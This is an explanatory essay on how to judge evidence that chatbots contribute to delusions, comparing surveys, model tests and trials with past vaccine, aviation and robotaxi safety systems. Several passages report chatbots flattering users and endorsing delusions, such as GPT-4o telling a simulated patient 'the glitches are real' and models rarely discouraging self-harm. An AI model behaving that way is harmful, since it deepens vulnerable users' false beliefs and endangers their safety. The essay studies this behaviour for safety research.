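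The survey of young Americans by Buck and Maheux shows how misleading this could be. Among AI users with high scores for early symptoms of psychosis, 22% used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. High scorers made up 47% of these heavy users (53 of 113) but only 26% of the lighter users (188 of 732). If only high scorers ever became psychotic, all at the same rate, and chatbots had no effect, heavy users would still become psychotic about 1.8 times as often as lighter users. A researcher who compared the two groups could easily mistake this difference for harm caused by chatbots.

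Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, call for studies that measure whether symptoms increase with the amount of chatbot use. Such a pattern is often good evidence of causation in drug research, where a doctor usually sets the dose. But chatbot users decide how much they use, and they may use more as they become more ill. The studies would have to measure symptoms and use repeatedly, starting before the symptoms became severe or the use became heavy. Even then, a hidden cause such as sleep loss might increase both.

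An experiment avoids this difficulty because researchers assign treatments at random. But Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to see whether users become more delusional. Researchers have therefore tested chatbots on imaginary patients and studied milder effects in volunteers.

### Chatbots and imaginary patients

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that expressed symptoms of psychosis and 79 neutral ones. They sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. Clinicians who did not know which version had produced each reply rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. The neutral messages were similar to the psychotic ones in length and language, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT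 Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), so any difference in ratings between the two sets is most likely due to the psychotic content.

For the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high after a psychotic message as after a neutral one (95% confidence interval 18 to 113). The odds ratio was 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto, the default for paying users. Another analysis of the same replies found an odds ratio of 26 for the free version, and PsyPost used that figure in its headline, *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*.

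With an odds ratio of 43, a poor reply is less than 43 times as likely for a psychotic message as for a neutral one. If 2% of neutral messages received a poor reply, the ratio would imply 47% for psychotic messages, or about 23 times as many. If 10% of neutral messages did, it would imply 83%, or about eight times as many. Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team saw no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The intervals are wide, so a real difference is possible, but the test doesn't show that GPT-5 was safer.

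Single messages are also a poor imitation of a delusional spiral. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that each reply can look harmless even when the whole conversation shows the user getting worse. Early simulations of longer conversations were still short, while real spirals can run to thousands of messages. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the simulated user reaches the stage of fixed beliefs and grandiosity by turns 7 to 9.

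In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls and colleagues used a much longer conversation. A researcher spent 116 turns with GPT-5 playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, presenting the replies as each model's own. They followed this with a test message, such as one in which Lee considers stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the models' replies to the test message from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behaviour.

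GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with the full history. Its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. With the full history, it told Lee that "the glitches are real". Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew. Their risk scores averaged 0.26 and 0.12 across all conditions, compared with 1.91 for Grok 4.1 Fast, the riskiest of the five models.

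The test has weaknesses. It used one imaginary patient and, with a few exceptions, one reply per message. The raters knew how much history each model had received. The GPT-4o version it tested was the original May 2024 release, not the more sycophantic 2025 version that OpenAI withdrew.

Experiments like these are good evidence that a model's design and the preceding conversation affect whether it endorses a delusion. They can't show how the endorsement affects a person, because Lee can't become ill.

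### Trials of changes in belief

Some experiments measure how chatbot replies affect real people's beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had volunteers try to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. The default replies of a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

A user who misjudges the likelihood ratio of a chatbot's agreement can end up in the same position. Suppose a user gives an idea odds of 1 to 1,000 and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false. After ten agreeing replies, the user would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and think the idea slightly more likely than not. If the chatbot always agrees, the true ratio is 1 and the user should not have changed the odds.

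*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model of this danger in which even a perfectly rational simulated user can spiral. The result is about simulated users, despite the word "cause" in the title, but it does undermine the assumption that only people with disordered thinking could be at risk.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory strengthened people's belief in it. A second conversation corrected the false claims. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people, whereas a sycophantic chatbot usually follows the user's lead. Believing a conspiracy theory more strongly is also very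 different from psychosis.

### Trials of loneliness and dependence

The newest trial took AI away from people instead of giving it to them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other.

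Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for two weeks (p = 0.03). This small effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also reported more in-person contact. The trial found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing, and Zhao and colleagues note that earlier trials of similar length had also found little change in wellbeing.

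Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This result is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey but only 66% of the one-day group did. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have affected their answers. 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so the trial is only indirect evidence about people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

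Other trials have looked at companionship and advice more directly. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games daily for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial with 1,400 American adults. Over three weeks, participants either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot in 12 sessions, or used no AI. The main finding is in the title. The trial also tracked whether people came to prefer AI to humans for personal advice, which is a closer measure of dependence than loneliness is. Random assignment of the chatbots makes it possible to separate the effect of sycophancy from that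 of chatbots in general.

Researchers can also vary the dose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used randomised trials to test five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Because the dose is assigned at random, researchers can answer the Naranjo scale's question about dose without the bias that arises when sicker people choose larger doses.

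A trial that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three loneliness trials with a total of 190 people. The average effect was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2.57 standard deviation reduction in loneliness to a 1.23 standard deviation increase, so the trials can't rule out a very large benefit or a very large harm.

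### Why trials miss rare harms

None of these trials could have detected an effect on psychosis. At the usual rate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, a group of 625 would produce about 0.006 cases in two weeks. If chatbots doubled the rate, the chance of seeing even one case would be a little over 1%.

To work out how many people a trial needs, let p₁ be the share who become ill without the chatbot and p₂ the share who become ill with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

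n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If chatbots raised the yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000:

n = 7.85 × (0.00009999 + 0.00019996) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The trial would need about 470,000 people for a year, and would expect roughly 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. The number needed falls quickly as the illness becomes more common:

| Risk without the chatbot | Risk with it | People needed in each group |
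|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 200 |

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. A study would need about 16 million people in each group to detect a 10% rise from 1 in 10,000. But among a billion users, that rise would mean 10,000 extra cases a year.

A trial that finds no cases is only slightly reassuring. By the same calculation as for an empty database, zero cases among 1,000 chatbot users would be compatible with a risk of up to about 0.3%, or up to about 3 million of a billion users.

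A trial would need fewer participants if it studied people at high risk. With 200 in each group, it could detect a doubling of risk from 10% to 20%. But researchers are least willing to expose these people to a chatbot that may harm them. It would be more defensible to offer some of them a safer chatbot or help cutting down, and compare them with others who carry on as usual. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes following high-risk adolescents over time, for instance after a hospital stay, without assigning anyone to a chatbot. Severe outcomes would be more common in such a study, but it would again have the problem that illness can drive chatbot use.

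### Releases and withdrawals

Product changes can serve as very large experiments if they reach some people before others. Suppose a new memory feature arrives in one country in April and in a similar country in July, and doctors in both record psychiatric emergencies. Between March and June, monthly emergencies per 100,000 users rise from 10 to 16 in the first country and from 10 to 12 in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

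(16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4 per 100,000 users a month

The rise in the second country is used to estimate the effect of news coverage, seasonal changes and anything else that affected both countries. The estimate is sound only if the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the feature. That assumption would be much safer if the company instead chose at random which users got the feature first, though someone would still have to find out which users became ill.

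Even a whole country may have too few users to reveal a modest effect. Among ten million users, about 665 would develop a new psychotic disorder in three months at the usual rate. A 10% rise would add about 67 cases, but chance alone would typically make two such countries differ by around 37, so the rise would be suggestive at best, though a doubling would be unmistakable.

The evidence on timing so far has no comparison group of this kind. In the 86 Human Line Project cases for which Morrin and colleagues had dates, most of the harms began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across conversations. The effects of two changes in the same month are hard to separate, and the number of users was also growing quickly. All of the reports arrived from August 2025 onwards, so harms that began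 shortly before then are probably over-represented.

Growth in ChatGPT use could explain why most of the Tennessee hospital cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Staff recorded 24 of the 28 interactions after that date. But ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to more than 900 million two years later. If it averaged 100 million before GPT-4o's release, about 87% of all use during the study period came afterwards, and we would expect about 24 of the 28 cases to fall after the release from growth alone.

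Withdrawing a model is like stopping a drug for many patients at once. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. If that model had been causing breakdowns, new cases should have fallen more steeply among people who had been using it than among similar people already using something else. A fall in total reported cases wouldn't be enough to show that the model was the cause, since press interest may have faded over the same months and reduced reporting. Former GPT-4o users may also have moved to another chatbot that agrees with them just as readily, which would hide the benefit of the withdrawal. Delusions can outlast the conversations that contributed to them, so researchers would need to date each case by when the symptoms began, not when the person sought help.

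## How voluntary reports have performed in drug safety and transport

Vaccine and aviation officials have used self-selected reports for decades, and later studies have sometimes shown whether the reports were right. Three vaccine alarms that each began with 15 or fewer cases turned out very differently.

### Fifteen infants and a rotavirus vaccine

US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine to protect infants against rotavirus, on 31 August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and was killing 20 to 40 people a year in the United States and about 600,000 children a year worldwide. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one segment of the bowel folds into another. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but the product label included it, along with a request for doctors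 to report any cases.

Those reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run together. Doctors, manufacturers and families can all file reports. In July 1999, CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* described the first 15 infants. Imaging confirmed the blockage in all 15. Eight needed surgery, and all recovered.

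The number of reports was unremarkable. Before the vaccine existed, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 each year, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. The number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose was therefore:

1,500,000 × (7 / 365) × (51 / 100,000) ≈ 15

Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Applying Masley's argument about chatbots here would have meant dismissing these cases.

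But the expected number covers all cases, while VAERS receives only some of them. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*, a 2001 analysis, matched the reports against the case lists of two other studies and estimated that 47% of cases had reached VAERS. The share must have been much lower when CDC had to decide, because CDC had 15 reports in early July and, by the end of the year, 112 for illnesses that began before mid-August.

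The timing of the cases was more suspicious than their number. Doctors are probably more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, which could by itself produce a cluster in the first week. But that wouldn't explain why all 12 infants fell ill between the third and seventh day. If each case had been equally likely to occur on any of the seven days, the chance of that would be about 2%. Patterns found after the fact can be due to chance, but three of the five cases in the vaccinated trial group had also occurred within a week of a dose.

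CDC then looked at two populations where the number of vaccinated infants was known. In the week after a dose, the rate was 314 per 100,000 infant-years at a health insurer in northern California and 292 in Minnesota, about six times the New York rate. The agreement between the two rates is weak evidence, because the first is based on one affected infant and the second on three. CDC called the evidence inconclusive and on 16 July advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November. Waiting carried little risk, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

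A better study had already begun on 27 May, after only nine reports. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) was a case-control study, which compares the history of people who have an illness with that of similar people who don't. It found that 17.2% of the infants with intussusception had received the vaccine, compared with 12.8% of the healthy infants. The odds ratio was modest, at about 1.4, but it takes no account of how recently the infants had been vaccinated. The effect was much larger in the few days when the reports had clustered. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a 2004 retrospective, infants were 37 times as likely to develop the blockage three to seven days after a first dose as infants who had not had the vaccine (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 110.1). In a separate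 study of 463,277 children, the figure was 30.

The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, less than a year after the first report. The vaccine had caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants, so one would expect only one or two extra cases among the 10,054 infants vaccinated in the original trial. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledges that the decision might be wrong for countries where rotavirus does far more damage.

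### Twelve children and the MMR vaccine

On 28 February 1998, *The Lancet* published *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998), a study of 12 children with developmental and bowel problems at a London hospital. The paper reported that the parents of eight children linked the start of behavioural symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, with an average gap of 6.3 days between the two. It conceded that it had not proved an association and mentioned possible "selection bias in a self-referred group". But it also said that the children had been "consecutively referred" to the bowel clinic, which made them sound like an ordinary series of patients.

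The General Medical Council's *Determination on Serious Professional Misconduct (SPM) and sanction* (2010), a ruling by the body that regulates British doctors, found that some of the children in Andrew Wakefield's vaccine study had no reported history of bowel symptoms or had been referred with his active involvement. The paper didn't mention that the project's purpose was to investigate a suspected new syndrome after vaccination. Wakefield also didn't tell the journal that he had accepted £50,000 in legal aid money through a solicitor who was preparing claims over the vaccine. When correspondents suggested that the selection was biased, he replied that the children had been referred through the normal channels, an answer the panel called dishonest.

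In *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (2011), the journalist Brian Deer traced how the families reached Wakefield. Deer reported that the solicitor had sent his clients and contacts a newsletter that listed bowel symptoms to look for and offered to put parents in touch with Wakefield. Campaigners against the vaccine referred other families. Hospital records show that 11 of the 12 families blamed the vaccine, rather than the eight reported in Wakefield's paper. Leaving out the other three shortened the longest gap between vaccination and first symptoms from four months to 14 days. One child's hospital summary dated the first symptoms to a month before the vaccination.

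Even if the study had been conducted honestly, it would have been weak evidence, because children receive the vaccine at around the age when parents first notice autism. Suppose doctors vaccinate 100,000 children, 1% of them are autistic, and their parents first notice signs at times spread evenly over the following year. About 38 families would notice the signs within two weeks of the vaccination by coincidence alone. A solicitor could find enough cases for a paper by reaching only a fraction of those families through a newsletter.

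Settling whether the MMR vaccine causes autism required studying children who had not been selected for their symptoms. *A population-based study of measles, mumps and rubella vaccination and autism* (Madsen, Hviid and colleagues, 2002) used Denmark's national registers of vaccinations and psychiatric diagnoses to follow all 537,303 children born there from 1991 to 1998. Vaccinated children were 0.92 times as likely as unvaccinated children to have a diagnosis of autistic disorder (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019) followed another 657,461 children, born from 1999 to 2010, none of whom were in the first study. It included 6,517 autism diagnoses, and its estimate was 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02), so any increase in risk would have to be small. It also found no clustering of diagnoses after vaccination and no consistent sign of extra risk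 among children who were already more likely to be autistic.

The first Danish study came out more than four years after the *Lancet* paper, which the journal took 12 years to retract. In the meantime, MMR vaccination fell in many countries, according to CIDRAP's *Report says 1998 vaccine-autism study was fraud*.

### Six blood clots after a Covid vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six reports of blood clots among more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 with clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, justified acting on so few cases by the need to alert hospitals at once. Doctors usually treat clots with the drug heparin, which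 could be dangerous for these patients.

Six cases could matter this much because the combination is so rare. Two comparisons also helped. European doctors had described the same syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology, and VAERS had no such reports for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which far more Americans had received.

Ten days later there were 15 confirmed cases in 7.98 million doses, and three of the patients had died. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes how a committee of outside experts weighed these cases against the vaccine's benefits. Resuming vaccination for all adults would cause an estimated 26 clotting cases over six months and prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from Covid. The balance was much closer for women under 50, for whom every million doses would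 cause about seven clotting cases and prevent about six deaths and 297 hospital admissions. The committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination with a warning, and the four who voted against wanted stronger language about younger women.

Officials could not undo all the effects of the pause by ending it. The share of American adults willing to take this vaccine had fallen from 49% before the pause to 19% a few days into it.

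Early reports correctly linked the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine to blood clots but gave an incomplete picture of who was affected and how often. Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, counted 54 cases and eight deaths among people vaccinated by the end of August 2021, and concluded that the evidence supported a causal link. The first 15 patients were all women, but 17 of the 54 were men. The reported rate rose from 0.9 per million doses to 1.9 and then 3.8, partly because the case definition was widened to include clots elsewhere in the body, and probably also because doctors now knew what to look for. In December 2021 the US vaccine advisory committee voted unanimously to recommend the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Janssen's. Both were plentiful by then.

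The warning may not have saved many of those who fell ill. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated after it. These numbers are too small to show whether the death rate changed, but Oliver and colleagues think severe cases progressed too fast for better-informed doctors to help.

### What the good alarms had in common

The true alarms differed from the false one in how the cases arrived and what investigators could check. The number of cases didn't distinguish them, since the false alarm had twice as many as the Johnson & Johnson alarm. The Human Line Project's reports about chatbots share some features with the true alarms and some with the false one.

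| | RotaShield | MMR | Johnson & Johnson | Chatbot delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route** | Open reporting system; seven states | Campaigners and a solicitor, undisclosed | Open reporting system | Web form, press coverage and searches, openly described |
| **Diagnosis** | Imaging in all 15 | Records contradicted some diagnoses | Physicians reviewed each case | Clinicians read written accounts |
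| **Onset** | Mostly days 3 to 7 | Days 1 to 14 as published; later or earlier in the records | Days 6 to 15 in the first 15 cases | Often gradual, over weeks of use |
| **Exposure** | About 1.5 million doses | Not used | 7.98 million doses | Rough user numbers |
| **Follow-up** | Controlled study began after nine reports | First large Danish study after four years | Expert review within days | No comparable controlled study of users |

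Whether onset can be dated probably matters most. A bowel blockage begins on a particular day and a vaccination is given on one, so investigators could compare the days just after a dose with other days. Autism and delusions both develop gradually, and people often settle on a starting date only after settling on a cause. The MMR paper also seemed to show symptoms clustering tightly after vaccination, until Deer compared it with notes doctors had made at the time. Dated chat logs could provide a similar check on claims about chatbots, provided somebody establishes when the user's symptoms began as well as when the chatbot first endorsed the delusions.

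Lawsuits alone don't discredit a set of cases. Some people in the chatbot lawsuits reached their lawyers through the Human Line Project, and their accounts may be entirely true. The problem in London was that readers didn't know about the solicitor, so they couldn't allow for his involvement. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, disclosed how they obtained their 19 chat logs, so readers can take the selection into account.

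### Comparing reports with other reports

CDC had one more reason for concern in 1999. VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield in under six months, but only four after all other vaccines in the previous eight years. Drug-safety reviewers make this kind of comparison routinely, because they often have plenty of reports and no reliable count of the people exposed. Their usual measure is the reporting odds ratio. Some invented numbers for chatbots show how it works:

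| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 540 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 1,460 |

reporting odds ratio = (60 / 540) ÷ (40 / 1,460) ≈ 4.1

Delusions are about four times as prominent among complaints about A as among complaints about its rivals, measured in odds. The 95% confidence interval comes from the four counts:

exp[ln(4.06) ± 1.96 × √(1/60 + 1/540 + 1/40 + 1/1,460)] = 2.7 to 6.1

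Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap.

The ratio corrects for some large biases. If A had twice as many users, both numbers in its row would double and the ratio would stay at 4.1. It would also stay the same if A's users were more inclined to complain about everything. If people report delusions more readily than billing errors, whichever chatbot they use, the whole first column grows, but the ratio doesn't change. In general, the unknown reporting probabilities cancel as long as each is the product of one factor for the chatbot and one for the type of problem.

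Publicity about a particular product breaks that condition. If a newspaper runs a series on delusions among A's users, and reports of them triple to 180 while nothing else changes, the ratio rises to 12.2 even though A is no more dangerous. If the series had covered every chatbot and tripled all reports of delusions, the ratio would have stayed at 4.1. RotaShield's label may have had a similar effect, since it included a request that doctors report this one illness after this vaccine. Reports rose from 15 to 112 after CDC's announcement in July 1999, so a ratio calculated then would have been much weaker evidence than one calculated in June.

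The ratio also depends on the number of other complaints. If A's developer fixes its software and halves the other 540 complaints, the ratio doubles to 8.1 even though delusions haven't increased. Because the ratio compares A with other chatbots, it can only show differences between them. If every chatbot doubled its users' risk of psychosis, the ratio would be 1. This is less of a problem for vaccine reviewers, because most vaccines don't cause intussusception.

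Nobody could calculate a useful ratio from the Human Line Project's cases, because the group doesn't collect complaints about wrong answers or lost files, so there are almost no other complaints to compare the cases with. A workable system would have to accept every kind of complaint about every major chatbot through the same form. It would also have to record the product, the model version and the date the problem began, and remove duplicates, such as separate reports of one case from a user and a relative.

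It would also need each product's share of use, broken down by purpose. The number of users cancels only if people use the products for much the same things. Suppose A hosts 40% of all long personal conversations but only 10% of everything else, and that it is exactly as safe as its rivals. It would then receive 40% of the reports of delusions and 10% of the other complaints:

(40 / 60) ÷ (10 / 90) = 6

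Product A would look far worse than its rivals only because lonely people prefer it. A company could publish what share of its conversations are personal without releasing any of them, and reviewers could then compare emotional conversations on Product A with those on other products.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

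The Aviation Safety Reporting System has passed on safety warnings since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes identifying details. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. This gives people a reason to report events that nobody else noticed, which most incident databases miss.

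The same incentive makes the reports useless for estimating rates. A pilot who thinks a controller saw the error has more reason to file than one who is sure nobody did, and NASA warns against using the reports to infer how common a problem is. Accident rates can be calculated without them, because investigators examine serious accidents whether or not anyone volunteers a report, and airlines count their flights.

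A similar system for chatbots might let a company's reviewers, or a psychiatrist, tell a body with no power to punish them about a conversation that nearly ended in a death. AI incident-reporting laws mostly concern harm that has already happened. Other companies could learn from the system's reports about a failure they might share, but a rise in those reports would be no better evidence of rising harm than a rise in reports to the Human Line Project.

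### Crash reports with logged miles

Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes that involve their automated driving systems, so the count doesn't depend on victims choosing to come forward, as it does with voluntary reports. The cars also log how far they drive, so Mengesha and colleagues could tell that crashes per mile fell between 2024 and 2025, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

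Judging whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers also requires a crash rate for human drivers, and the data for that are worse. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the largest US operator, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same cities.

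Crash figures for human drivers come from police records, and people often don't call the police. US regulators estimate that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries or about 60% of those that only damage property. A robotaxi's sensors record even a light bump, so comparing a company's reports directly with police records would make its cars look worse than they are. For minor crashes, correcting for unreported cases can reverse the result. Suppose police record 2 minor crashes per million miles of human driving and a fleet reports 3, so the fleet's rate looks 50% higher. If police miss 60% of minor human crashes, the human rate is really 5 per million miles, and the fleet's rate is 40% lower.

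The size of the correction is disputable. The national estimate comes from a telephone survey, so it depends on people's memories and on who agreed to answer. Drivers in San Francisco may also call the police less often than drivers elsewhere. Unreported injuries are probably milder than reported ones, so adding them to the human total could exaggerate the benefit of a driverless car. Waymo's researchers corrected the human rate for injuries of any severity but not the rate for serious injuries, which are much less likely to go unreported. The 85% figure therefore doesn't depend on the survey, but it is based on so few driverless crashes that the true reduction could be much smaller.

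Waymo has as much interest in a flattering result as OpenAI does. But because the regulator publishes the crash reports, outsiders can recount the crashes, apply a different correction and see whether the conclusion still holds. They can't check OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania in this way.

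## Ways to combine reports with logs and studies

The RotaShield investigation divided the work between sources. Reports raised the suspicion, and a separate controlled study tested it. Research on chatbot delusions can follow a similar sequence, in which each source answers the question it suits best:

| Question | Best source | Progress on chatbot delusions |
|---|---|---|
| What might be going wrong? | Reports, with the logs behind them | Hundreds of accounts, 19 sets of logs |
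| How often does the pattern occur? | Random samples of company logs | Company estimates that outsiders can't check |
| Does it cause harm? | Experiments and matched comparisons | Tests on models and volunteers, but no matched comparison of users |
| Who fell ill or died? | Clinical and official records | Two hospital systems, mostly without the chats |

People reported that chatbots had encouraged their delusions, and the logs of 19 users confirmed that this happened. *DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, turned those logs into 589 conversation excerpts that anyone can replay to a new model. All the models tested gave fewer delusional replies than the original chatbots, but a model can do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had one of the largest falls in delusional replies, yet it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies,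 compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots and 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

The replay can't show whether a better reply would have helped anyone. The researchers score each new reply and discard it, so the next user message still comes from the original transcript, even though a real user might have written something quite different after a chatbot disagreed. Measuring the effect on people requires comparing people who received different replies.

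### Comparing harmed users with similar users

A matched comparison starts with a person who reports a harm and agrees to share the full log. The company then finds several users who joined in the same month, resembled that person in age and early use, and stayed well. Reviewers read the early part of every log without knowing which users fell ill.

Suppose such a study has 200 harmed users and 800 others. In the early logs, the chatbot endorsed an implausible belief for 80 of the harmed users and 160 of the others:

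odds ratio = (80 / 120) ÷ (160 / 640) ≈ 2.7

Because delusions are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so users who received an endorsement would be about 2.7 times as likely to develop delusions as users who did not. The study needs only 1,000 people, far fewer than a randomised trial of such a rare harm would need.

The result depends heavily on how the harmed users entered the study. If victims are 2.7 times as likely to share a log when the chatbot encouraged them, that alone would account for the whole ratio. Hospital staff could reduce this problem by inviting every patient with new delusions who had used a chatbot, whatever the chats contained.

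Reviewers should code only messages from before the first symptoms, since a person who is already delusional will give the chatbot more delusions to endorse. Researchers should also avoid matching people on total hours of use. If flattery does harm by keeping people talking, comparing only people who talked for equally long would hide part of the effect.

Some confounders, such as sleep loss, won't be in the logs. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend a measure called the E-value, which estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR:

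E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

A ratio of 2.7 gives an E-value of about 4.8. Poor sleep would explain the whole result if it were 4.8 times as common among users who received an endorsement and also multiplied the risk of delusions by 4.8. One of these links can be weaker than the E-value if the other is stronger, although Srivastava and Sah describe the E-value as a minimum for both. For example, a ratio of 1.8 has an E-value of 3. Early symptoms that were only 1.8 times as common among heavy users, as in Buck and Maheux's survey, could still explain such a ratio if they came before every case of psychosis.

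The comparison also needs logs from people who had worrying conversations but came to no harm. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share these borderline cases along with confirmed ones.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how many cases are on neither. Imagine that a support group has 300 cases, newspapers have covered 60, and 30 people are on both lists. The group knows about half of the newspapers' cases. If the newspapers found their cases independently, the group probably knows about half of all cases:

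total = 300 × 60 / 30 = 600

The lists name 330 different people, so 270 would be unseen. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Journalists often find people through support groups, which breaks the assumption of independence. If the group had introduced 20 of the 30 shared cases to the newspapers, those 20 would say nothing about how many cases the group had missed. Leaving them out of the newspapers' list changes the answer:

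total = 300 × 40 / 10 = 1,200

Referrals had inflated the overlap, which halved the estimate. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) compares the error to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them in the second catch.

Referrals are common among the chatbot cases. Allan Brooks, for example, reached his lawyers through one. Moore and colleagues took cases from the Human Line Project and journalists, recruited through a Bloomberg feature about chatbot delusions, and interviewed many of the 19 users for a separate study. The overlap between the support group, the press and the research is therefore a poor basis for estimating the number of unseen cases.

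Other problems make the estimate too high. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* discusses people who avoid a second survey after taking part in the first, which lowers the overlap. Plaintiffs who avoid reporters on their lawyers' advice would have the same effect. Missed matches would also raise the estimate. If an analyst recognised only 20 of the 30 shared cases, it would rise from 600 to 900. *Summarizing methods for estimating population size for key populations*, a review of HIV research, notes that matching is hard when lists don't record the same identifier. The Human Line Project removed all identifiers before giving its reports to Morrin and colleagues, which protected people's privacy but made the reports very difficult to match to another list.

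The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair of lists because they draw largely on the same news coverage, which inflates the overlap. They also define incidents slightly differently, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, and a composite entry in one may have no counterpart in the other.

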